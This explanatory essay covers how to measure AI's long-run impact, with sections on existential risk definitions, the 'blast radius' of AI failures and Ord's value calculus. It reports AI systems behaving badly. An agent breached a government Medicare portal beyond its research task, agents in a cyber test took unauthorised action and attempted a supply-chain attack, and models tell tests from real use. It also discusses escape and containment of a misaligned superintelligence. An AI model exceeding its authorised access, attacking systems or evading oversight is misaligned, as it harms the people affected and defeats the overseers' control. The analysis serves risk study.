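# How to measure the scale of AI's long-run impact, and what "unbounded" impact means

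## What does it mean to say that AI's long-run impact is large?

The long-run impact of artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference that AI makes to human history over centuries or longer, beyond its effects on this decade's jobs, prices and elections. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts who write about it mostly consider advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, including research and planning. Some of them believe that such systems could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Believing in this danger involves two claims, one about how probable a disaster is and one about how big it would be. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept either one and reject the other.

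Fattahi's (2026) February summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed gold-medal performance in mathematics, PhD-level results on science tests, and AI agents that reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. It also warned that safeguards were not keeping pace and that some models were learning to tell a safety test from real use.

### Probability, severity, total effect and influence

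"Large" can refer to four different quantities here, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Safety engineers define probability and severity separately. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product safety rules draw on, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which plots hazards from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. Severity is how bad an event would be if it happened, and an analyst can be confident about it while having almost no idea of the probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger from highly capable AI agents as extreme in severity and unknown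 in likelihood, and argues for precaution on that basis. The test scores that AI companies publish don't establish either quantity. As Touzet and colleagues note, a capability score measures a source of risk, and an analyst still has to work out who would use the capability, against what, and with what result.

A third sense of impact is total effect, which includes everything a technology changes, good and bad, for as long as the changes last. Electricity has had an enormous total effect, but hardly anyone thinks it threatens human survival.

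The fourth quantity is influence, meaning how much anyone can change the effect. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) defines the "influentialness" of a time as the expected good that a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, as opposed to investing it for later. Influence in this sense depends partly on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. That person lived at a pivotal time but had no influence. A high risk of extinction that nobody can reduce also gives nobody influence, so it is no guide to action. The measure matters in practice because invested money grows: at a real return of 5% a year, a fund is about 17,000 times larger after 200 years, so a patient donor needs unusually good opportunities now to justify spending immediately.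 Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, but the distinction between a large effect and a changeable one does not depend on how they are resolved.

An event can rank very high on one of these quantities and very low on the others. A nearby gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a stellar explosion, could be about as severe as an event can get. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes the probability of one over a century as extremely small, as it does for other natural hazards. Nobody today could stop one.

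### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. The definition comes from Bostrom, who calls a risk existential if it threatens to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or to permanently destroy most of its chance to develop well. This wording deliberately covers more than *Homo sapiens*. If people evolved, or altered themselves, into what biologists would class as a new species, that need not be a loss.

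Bostrom sorts the possibilities by whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation has close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. Humanity might die out before reaching it. It might survive but never get there, because it collapses for good, levels off, or collapses and recovers endlessly. It might get there in a way that is flawed beyond repair, or get there in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards.

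Why not simply say "extinction"? Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is impatient with the phrase in that title and asks what could possibly be similarly bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has an answer, in the form of three cases:

- a war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns;
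- a totalitarian regime uses technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly;
- extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

In each of these cases, most of the value that the future might have held is lost, even if humanity doesn't go extinct early. Extinction is also too broad a test, as Greaves points out, because the heat death of the universe will eventually end even a civilisation that does everything right. Extinction would be catastrophic if it came early, so Greaves counts as existential any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that some moral theories deny that.

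Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI and looks permanent. If "existential catastrophe" means an event that does in fact destroy most of the future's value, nobody alive at the time can be certain that one has happened, since the regime might fall after a century. This definition also covers some odd cases. Helping a stranger across the road could, through a chain of accidents that changes who is born, lead to a tyranny a hundred years later, and the help would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds it more natural to define the term by the loss of *expected* value, which an observer can estimate at the time. This definition seems more usable for AI, because several of the outcomes in question would leave people alive and arguing about whether the damage was reversible.

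*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the definition to AI and identifies three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment, the least familiar, means that people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and any realistic means of regaining it, though they might remain healthy and prosperous throughout. It could happen through gradual delegation to AI, with no single disaster marking when it occurred.

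### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

To compare an existential catastrophe with lesser harms, Bostrom splits the size of a loss into two parts, which form the axes of a grid. *Scope* is how many people are at risk: one person, a region or group, most of the world, many generations, or nearly all future generations (which Bostrom calls "pan-generational"). *Severity*, in a narrower sense than the one above, is how badly the event affects each of them. It ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 essay with an earlier version of the grid, called severity "intensity", which is perhaps the clearer word. Probability would be a third axis.

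| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Nuclear war that kills billions, with recovery within a generation |
| Trans-generational | Several centuries of harsher climate | Collapse of civilisation that lasts for centuries and then ends |
| Pan-generational | Permanent loss of many wild species | Extinction, or a world tyranny that never ends |

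The personal and local examples, and the ozone layer, come from the 2002 essay. The other entries are illustrations of Bostrom's definitions.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) place harms from AI on the same scale. An AI failure that cuts power to a region is a local disaster, endurable for most of the people affected. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population at the time. One of the worst events of the twentieth century therefore falls short of the 10% threshold if only deaths are counted. Extinction belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

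The difference between a recoverable global disaster and that last cell is larger than it looks. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far greater, because the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Killing the last 1% would prevent all of that future history. Bostrom adds that the world wars and the 1918 pandemic scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century.

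*A New Typology of Risks*, an early critique from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that the grid's scope axis mixes space with time. The personal, local and global categories describe how widely a harm spreads, while the generational category describes how long it lasts. The grid therefore has no obvious cell for a harm that is both local and permanent, such as a region that stays poisonous forever. The grid also only ranks harms, so it doesn't show whether one cell is ten times worse than its neighbour or a trillion times worse.

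### The argument from large impacts

One case for paying attention to AI starts from its total effect and needs no particular disaster. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, set it out in a talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Effects that carry forward to later generations matter more than effects confined to the present; technology will probably make the distant future very different from today; and AI stands out among the technologies likely to bring large changes. Working on AI therefore looks like a good way to gain leverage over the future. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, gave the reasoning its name, the "argument from large impacts". AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) breaks it into five steps:

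1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world of its time, relative to other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term path.
3. Other things equal, a development with large effects on the future is better worth influencing than one with small effects.
4. Some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks tractable.
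5. Advanced AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

People usually support step 1 by comparing AI with the industrial revolution. In Ngo's weak version of the argument, advanced AI produces an economic jump at least as big. In the strong version, AI makes humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and because intelligence gave people control of the world, control would pass to the machines unless someone found a reliable way to prevent it. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, considers the possibility that AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, and finds the closest precedents in the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming. People who expect slow change accept much of this. IMF (2025), in its magazine *Finance & Development*, allowed that AI may rival steam, electricity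 and computing, but added that history suggests the full economic effect will take time. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the proponents of treating AI as a "normal technology", who count electricity and the internet as normal too and expect AI's effect to be gradual, even if transformative. Step 1 is therefore fairly well supported, and the disagreement about it is mostly over speed.

Step 4 is much weaker, and Garfinkel's 2018 talk is largely about why. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people living today would have been living through one of the most important events in history, yet it is hard to name anything he could have done with a lasting and foreseeable benefit. An important event gives people leverage only if its outcome could go either way and will then last. Ngo replies that AI will arrive faster than industry did, which would concentrate power in fewer hands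 during the transition and make the outcome easier to influence. This is reasonable, but Ngo offers it as a personal guess, and whoever holds that power will have most of the influence. Garfinkel did not conclude that people should leave the subject alone, since in 2018 perhaps fewer than a hundred people worked on AI safety or governance with the very long run in view, and no other cause seemed to offer surer leverage.

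### Which development, and compared with what?

Two further objections concern the meaning of the argument's terms. AI Impacts asks what counts as a "development". Modern science could be one, and so could another year of functioning world agriculture, or a small improvement to a single algorithm. The more things an analyst groups together, the bigger the development becomes, so "AI will have an unusually large impact" may partly reflect how much the word covers. The difficulty gets worse when the argument moves from importance to danger. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a shorter version, in which AI will have very large impacts and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The same page gives the counterexample of continued electricity production, which has a vast impact compared with stopping it, though nobody infers from this that electricity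 companies threaten human survival. One solution is to choose the unit to suit the decision at hand, and to ask about the effect of a particular law or a particular company's release. This gives "impact" a definite meaning, but gives up the sweeping comparison that made the argument attractive.

The other objection is that the baseline is usually left unspecified. An impact is a difference between two worlds, and AI Impacts points out that people rarely name the second one. It might be a world with no AI, or one that stays much as it is today forever. Both are very unlikely, and it is not obvious why the difference from either should guide what we do now. Benthall makes a similar point with an example. Suppose AI helps someone design a virus that could kill everyone. Such a virus must be physically possible, so without AI somebody might have designed it anyway, only later. On this view, AI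 has mainly changed when the danger arrives, and the sensible response is to spend on public health and on liability rules that cover anyone who makes such a virus, with or without AI.

This is a good objection to careless estimates of impact, which depend heavily on how much of an outcome would have happened anyway (philosophers call this contingency). But timing can matter a great deal too. Public health institutions take years to build, and a virus that arrives before them could do harm that a later one could not. The example also fits poorly where the AI system is itself the threat. Benthall treats that case separately, as a question about how well human societies resist domination, and thinks social scientists are better placed to answer it than people who test language models.

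Even with its terms repaired, the argument from large impacts doesn't explain how a large impact would lead to an existential outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of severe disruption is weaker than evidence of an existential outcome, and that separate support is needed to show why the harm would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why the survivors would not recover. Bostrom asks for the same support when he considers a collapse after nuclear war, since one might expect people to rebuild eventually. The industrial revolution transformed nearly every society on Earth, but it provides none of that support. A change of that size caused by AI could belong in almost any cell of Bostrom's grid, or in none of them if its effects were mostly good.

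## What is the blast radius of a technology, and when is it unbounded?

The blast radius of a technology is how much damage one failure of it can do, in space, in time and in people affected. It describes the severity of a failure, not its probability or the technology's total effect. Industrial machinery transformed the world, but a boiler that exploded in 1850 killed only the people near it. A failure of AI could do wider damage if AI has a larger blast radius.

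The term "blast radius" comes from explosives, where it means the distance within which a blast does a given kind of damage. A bomb has several radii, since windows break much farther away than walls fall. Each grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy, because the blast spreads through a volume, so a bomb eight times as powerful reaches about twice as far. Software engineers use the term for the share of a service that fails when one part breaks or somebody ships a bad update, and there physical distance hardly matters. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, because they all ran the same program and fetched the same file. Engineers limit the radius by sending an update to a few machines first, splitting a service into parts that can fail separately, and giving each program only the permissions it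 needs.

People who secure AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) use "blast radius" much as software engineers do, to mean whatever an agent could damage with the accounts and permissions it holds. People who worry about existential catastrophe extend the term to everything a failed AI system could go on to take or destroy.

### The four parts of a blast radius

One number can't describe failures as different as these, so it helps to ask how far a failure spreads, whether it spreads by itself, how long the damage lasts, and whether the survivors can recover. Risk analysts already use similar categories. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorts AI risks along seven dimensions, including reach (whether the harm falls on people outside the activity that caused it) and linearity (whether causes run in a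 straight line or feed back on themselves). Chin also cites work that asks whether a harm cascades and how hard it is to reverse. The labels need some care, because Chin groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as linear risks whose harm stays mostly with those directly involved, which doesn't seem to fit a contagious virus.

The size of a technology's blast radius depends most on whether its failures spread by themselves. Suppose each instance of a failure causes, on average, R further instances. If R is below 1, one starting case leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two when R is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the failure can grow until it has nothing left to affect or someone brings R back down, so a small increase in R near 1 can turn a local accident into a global one. When R is 2, a failure that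 starts with one person can reach everyone on Earth in about 33 rounds.

Fission in a nuclear reactor spreads by itself only while the fuel stays packed together. Once an explosion scatters the fuel, the radioactive material can still travel, but it no longer multiplies. In 1986, wind and rain carried caesium from Chernobyl to hill farms in Wales, where restrictions on sheep lasted until 2012. But caesium-137 decays at a fixed rate, so half of it is gone in 30 years and about 99.9% in 300. The town next to the plant is still empty, but people elsewhere could send help, and the plant's last working reactor ran until 2000.

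An engineered virus would multiply in the people it infected, so where it started would have little effect on how far it spread. It would still need hosts, and it would spread less as people became immune or kept apart. A virus also has no aims, so it couldn't deliberately target people on islands it hadn't reached. The deaths would be permanent, but the population could recover unless the survivors were too few or too scattered to rebuild.

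A misaligned superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work, pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend and would reject. If someone built one and it escaped, it could copy itself wherever it found computers to run on and change its methods when people blocked them, so R would depend partly on its own planning. Its goals need not fade with time the way caesium decays or an epidemic burns out. Survivors would have to recover while the system was still there and more capable than they were. This scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes that the system could keep its hardware running and that better thinking would give it real power over the world.

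### The argument over "unbounded"

In 2024, a commenter on the web forum LessWrong called the blast radius of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the same thing as advanced AI) "unbounded". The comment appeared under Sotala's *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist* (2024), an essay about losing interest in a movement that hoped technology would cure ageing. Two commenters had started arguing about whether to pause AI development. One opposed a pause because people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die during the delay. The other thought a long period of preparation could make the first AGI much safer.

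The opponent of the pause doubted that people had ever prepared at length for a technology before trying it, since there is no reward for meeting a need you don't yet have. The supporter offered basic science and pure mathematics as examples, but agreed that when people can run an experiment, they normally just run it. The supporter argued that AGI should be an exception because of how far the damage from a failure could spread. Engineers usually learn by trial: when a bridge falls, an inquiry finds out why, and the next bridge is better. Nobody can learn that way from a failure that nobody survives. The supporter granted that unprecedented things are less plausible, but pointed out that such a failure could not have a precedent, because no one would be left to remember it.

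That last point is correct, but it applies mainly to total disasters. Survivors will never find one in their past, whether their world is safe or has merely been lucky, so they can learn little about the risk from its absence. But people do survive partial disasters and near misses, and a technology that could destroy everything might well cause some of those first.

The opponent answered that no AI model trained so far had shown an unbounded blast radius, and asked what would count as evidence of one. If someone demonstrated a major danger, the sensible response might be licences and inspections, like those for cobalt-60, a radioactive metal used in medicine and industry. Just as a stronger radioactive source needs thicker shielding, a stronger AI would need more layers of isolation, and the opponent could not imagine a point at which extra layers would stop working.

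The physics of shielding shows how optimistic this analogy is. About 1.2 centimetres of lead halves the gamma radiation from cobalt-60, and each further 1.2 centimetres halves it again, so a source a thousand times stronger needs only about 12 centimetres more. If AI behaved like this, safety measures would only have to grow linearly as the danger grew exponentially. But a capable AI system that was trying to get out would search for gaps in its containment, which gamma rays don't do. People also want to use the system, which means letting its output through the containment so they can read it and act on it.

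The supporter instead separated the stakes of a failure from the difficulty of containing it. AGI's blast radius is unbounded in the same way as humanity's own, the supporter wrote, because either could take over the whole future. There may be many ways to contain the blast, and alignment (giving an AI goals that people would endorse) would make it a good thing. The claim was only about how much is at stake if an uncontained failure happens. How easily people can contain one depends on whether AI systems become reliably aligned before they become overwhelmingly powerful. If they do, containment is manageable for as long as anyone needs it. If the power comes first, people will need containment when they can't achieve it.

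The supporter is right that these are separate questions, and the comparison with humanity is useful. A few hundred thousand years ago our ancestors were one African primate among many, and the record of earlier primates gave no sign that one of them would settle every continent. But a claim about uncontained failures doesn't establish how often failures go uncontained, so it can't settle on its own whether to pause. The opponent's question about evidence also went unanswered.

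The supporter had one more argument, meant to work without that kind of evidence. If careful preparation gives little advantage, then an AI that thinks very fast gains little from it and is less dangerous. If preparation gives a large advantage, people need it too. This argument depends on the two kinds of preparation being alike. But an AI would be planning how to act in a world that people have already described in great detail, while people would be preparing for a machine that nobody has yet built, and their preparation could easily go much worse.

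### Unbounded in reach, or unbounded in mathematics

The LessWrong commenter's "unbounded" is best read as unbounded in reach, meaning that only physical limits are sure to stop the failure. Those limits make the possible loss vast but finite. In mathematics, by contrast, a loss function is unbounded if, for any number you name, some possible outcome has a larger loss. The expected loss may then be infinite or undefined.

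A failure can be unbounded in loss without being unbounded in reach, and the reverse. A trader who sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less, faces a loss with no maximum because a share price has no maximum, but the trade may ruin only the trader. A self-spreading failure that killed every person on Earth and went no further would have a definite maximum of about eight billion deaths, plus the loss of whatever those people's descendants would have had. The distinction matters because an infinite expected loss seems to justify any precaution, however expensive, while a claim about reach does not support that conclusion.

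### Two calculations about bombs

Answering the opponent's question would require showing in advance whether a failure has a limit. Nuclear physicists faced a version of this problem, and *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares two of their calculations. One concerned Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would do nothing, but it turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen writes that it caused many deaths, though the number is in dispute.

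The Castle Bravo test was a terrible mistake, but its damage had a limit. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so a yield two and a half times the forecast carried the blast only about 36% farther. The fallout went much farther, but it did not multiply as it spread. The explosion ended when the bomb used up its fuel, and the physicists survived to learn that lithium-7 had caused the extra yield.

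The other calculation tested whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller raised the worry in 1942, during early planning for the atomic bomb. A bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might do the same to the air next to it, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe soon worked out that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, after several bombs had exploded.

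The three physicists compared how much energy a pocket of very hot air would gain and lose. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses energy mainly when radiation from its fast-moving electrons escapes. If the losses are larger than the gains, the pocket cools and the reaction dies out, as an epidemic does when R is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought realistic. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around a hundred billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The main calculation also left out a further cooling effect that would have widened the margin. They still recommended more work because the experimental evidence was limited.

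Nielsen is glad that the physicists got lithium wrong and nitrogen right. Luck may have contributed to that outcome, but so did their methods. Castle Bravo's designers relied on their best guess about lithium-7, while the atmosphere calculation used a deliberately pessimistic figure for the reaction that nobody had measured. A best guess may be good enough when the damage would stay local, but people need an upper bound when a failure has no local limit.

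An AI equivalent would have to compare how fast a runaway system could gain copies, computers, money and human helpers with how fast people could take them away. It would then have to show that the losses would exceed the gains even on pessimistic assumptions and under conditions that nobody has tried. To start measuring the gains, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built one test of whether models can replicate themselves and another of whether agents can break out of a closed computing environment. But tests like these give only lower bounds on what models can do, since the institute has found that agents score higher when testers raise the cap on computing power. Some models can also tell a test from real use. The losses depend on how quickly people notice and respond, which can't be calculated from physical constants.

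### Do failures get worse as AI gets more powerful?

Nielsen thinks the world has become easier to destroy over the past century. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in Nielsen's view, bioengineering had plausibly made much smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction. Superintelligence might find new dangers of this kind ten or a hundred times faster than people have, while society's defences still develop only as fast as its institutions can act. On this account, AI could have a huge blast radius without going rogue, by uncovering other technologies that have one.

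Nielsen's example of fire is more encouraging. People fireproof buildings, fit alarms and enforce codes rather than trying to make matches safe, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. This is probably the best support for the LessWrong opponent's view that protection can keep up with a hazard. But most fires are small, and cities had many chances to learn from them.

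Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, draw a strange conclusion from the idea that failures grow with power. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her chalk is a mistake, because she will break a few bones if she falls now and may die if she falls later. The argument about AI has the same structure:

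1. At some point AI will fail badly, in a way directly responsible for, say, 10,000 or more deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't take it.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, and they invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

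Someone who rejects premise 1 has to believe that safety work is reliable enough to offset the greater harm of a late failure. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm, a late failure does k units, and safety work has a probability q of preventing failure. With safety work, the expected harm is (1 − q)k, which is less than 1 only if q is greater than 1 − 1/k. If a late failure is ten times worse, safety work has to succeed more than 90% of the time, and if it is a thousand times worse, more than 99.9%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider "arbitrary danger", where the possible harm has no inherent limit and safety work would have to be arbitrarily close to perfect. This is close to the mathematical sense of "unbounded", but the argument doesn't depend on it. They reply that if the harm does have a maximum, the reasoning still holds until AI is powerful enough to reach it.

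They doubt that safety can get anywhere near these figures, because every safeguard depends at some stage on fallible people and devices. Safety also requires precision, which gets harder as the target shrinks. The bullseye may be a tenth of a dartboard's area and more than ten times as hard to hit, while doing damage takes no aim. They think using AI to build the safeguards wouldn't fully solve this. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would do more damage.

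Another reply accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures such as developing an antiviral drug for a known threat, and they concede that handholds fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, since they would make a fall less likely and less harmful. Their worry is partly about timing. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes year 5 and year 15 equally likely instead, the average date stays the same but the expected damage rises to 125 units.

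The most convincing objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. I think this objection is almost decisive if early failures don't halt development.

Cappelen and colleagues themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack bigger, because the town is now hit first, but of course you should save it. They answer that with AI, nobody can be sure the later disasters are coming regardless, and a small early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but it means an early failure is worth having only if it leads people to stop or learn something, and the four premises don't establish that it would. If developers carry on as before, the world suffers both the small failure and the large one.

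### What the failures of 2026 show

Some AI failures in 2026 were small. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines, and it tried one technique after another until it got in. It reached non-public files, though the portal holds non-sensitive information. As of late September, investigators had found no evidence that it had accessed personal data or compromised the wider network. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

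The blast radius of this breach was small on all four parts. The known damage covered one portal, or a handful of systems at most, and there is no report that the agent copied itself or left anything lasting behind. Recovery was never in doubt. Judging by the public account, the breach stayed small because of what the agent was looking for and what the portal happened to hold. Worryingly, vigilance had little to do with it. OpenAI said it learned of the June breach only in August, while reviewing its models' misaligned activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox, and the country's cyber security centre heard five days later.

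During a routine cyber test at the AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. This bears on the second part of a blast radius, because one successful attack can reach everyone who depends on the software or service. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests and says it has more work to do.

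In December, the AI Security Institute tested what AI models can do when someone directs them to attack a network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest of 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in computing costs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

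The conditions favoured the models because the testers had switched off the safeguards that public users face, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. Breaking into one network is also only the first part of a blast radius. The December test did not measure whether a model could spread from one organisation to the next, hold on to what it had taken, or survive a determined effort to remove it.

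Some of these limits may not last. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, though it cautioned that they might not match the closed models' most recent jumps. If they do, attackers will be able to run a similar model without safeguards. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months.

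The small failures of 2026 don't settle whether a later system will have an unbounded blast radius. *The Problem*, which sets out the views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. People who believe this and people who think shielding will always keep up would both expect today's weaker systems to cause limited harm. They disagree about what happens to detection and containment as the systems improve. The evidence so far is thin, but it doesn't favour the shielding view. A model took over a hardened test network in little more than five hours, and one of the world's best-resourced AI companies didn't notice until August what its own agent had done in June.

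## How is the value of a change to the long-run future calculated?

Measuring how much worse human extinction would be than a breach of one government portal requires a common unit. Philosophers who study the very long run mostly use value added up over time. They calculate the difference between the future's total value with an event and its total value without it. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the mathematics for several kinds of change in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

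### The area under the curve

Ord draws the future as a curve on a graph. The horizontal axis is time in years, with today at t = 0, and the height of the curve, v(t), is the value that humanity realises per year at time t. Today's height is v0. The curve stops at τ (the Greek letter tau), when humanity's future ends, so τ is also how long that future lasts. The value of the whole future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals its average height, v̄, times its length:

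V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ = v̄ × τ

An event that changes the future produces a new curve, and the event's value is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

The value of a future is its length multiplied by how good it is on average. A typical species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If humanity lasted that long, and the average century were a thousand times as good as this one, the future would be worth ten million times as much as the present century.

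The height of the curve measures different things on different moral theories. For a classical utilitarian, it is the happiness in the world at that moment minus the suffering. Other people might include knowledge, art, equality or the natural world. The method assumes that value is roughly quantitative, since otherwise adding it up makes no sense, and that it is separable over time, so the value of one year doesn't depend on what happens in other years. The second assumption excludes a theory that ranks histories by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because on that theory whether an extra century of fairly happy people is good or bad depends on how happy everyone else was. The method also doesn't account for rights or duties that don't reduce to value.

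Ord also gives a year of value the same weight whenever it comes. Economists normally discount the future, partly because a dollar today can earn interest and people later will probably be richer. Ord accepts these reasons for discounting money, but they don't apply to wellbeing itself. He also rejects discounting other people's wellbeing out of a plain preference for good things to come sooner. He would account for the chance that humanity won't survive that long by comparing curves of different lengths. He considers only futures that end at some point, which keeps V finite.

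An example with invented numbers makes the formulas easier to compare. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of value a year today, and that this rises steadily to 10 a year over the next century as AI and other technologies spread, then stays at 10 until humanity's future ends in a million years. The whole future is then worth just under 10 million units.

### Getting the benefits sooner

One reason to develop AI quickly is that people would get its benefits earlier. Ord calls this kind of change an advancement. It shifts the whole curve left by a short time, δt, as if every kind of progress had jumped ahead by that amount.

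To find its value, cut the first δt years off the old curve. Call the area of that slice A and the area of the rest B, so that V = A + B. After the advancement, humanity skips slice A and starts at the beginning of B. If the end date is fixed, humanity gets through B with δt years to spare, and the curve carries on a little further than it would have done. Call that additional slice C. The new total is B + C, so the change is C − A. Both slices are thin enough to treat as rectangles of width δt, with heights of vτ (the value per year at the end) and v0:

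δV ≈ (vτ − v0) δt

If everything happens a year sooner, humanity in effect trades a year at today's level for a year at the final level. In the example, this is worth about 10 − 1 = 9 units.

But the end might come sooner as well. If it moves by the same δt, there is no slice C. The new total is just B, and all that the advancement has done is remove slice A:

δV ≈ −v0 δt

In the example, that is −1, because every later year arrives earlier but humanity loses one year at today's level and gains nothing to replace it. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which gets you to the great songs sooner but means you hear one fewer song.

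Which formula applies depends on whether faster progress would bring humanity's end sooner. Progress doesn't change when the sun will burn out or when an asteroid will hit. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress were faster. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would belong in this second group, since it couldn't arrive before someone had built it. Forethought points out that the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives doesn't show whether progress has also been bringing the end closer.

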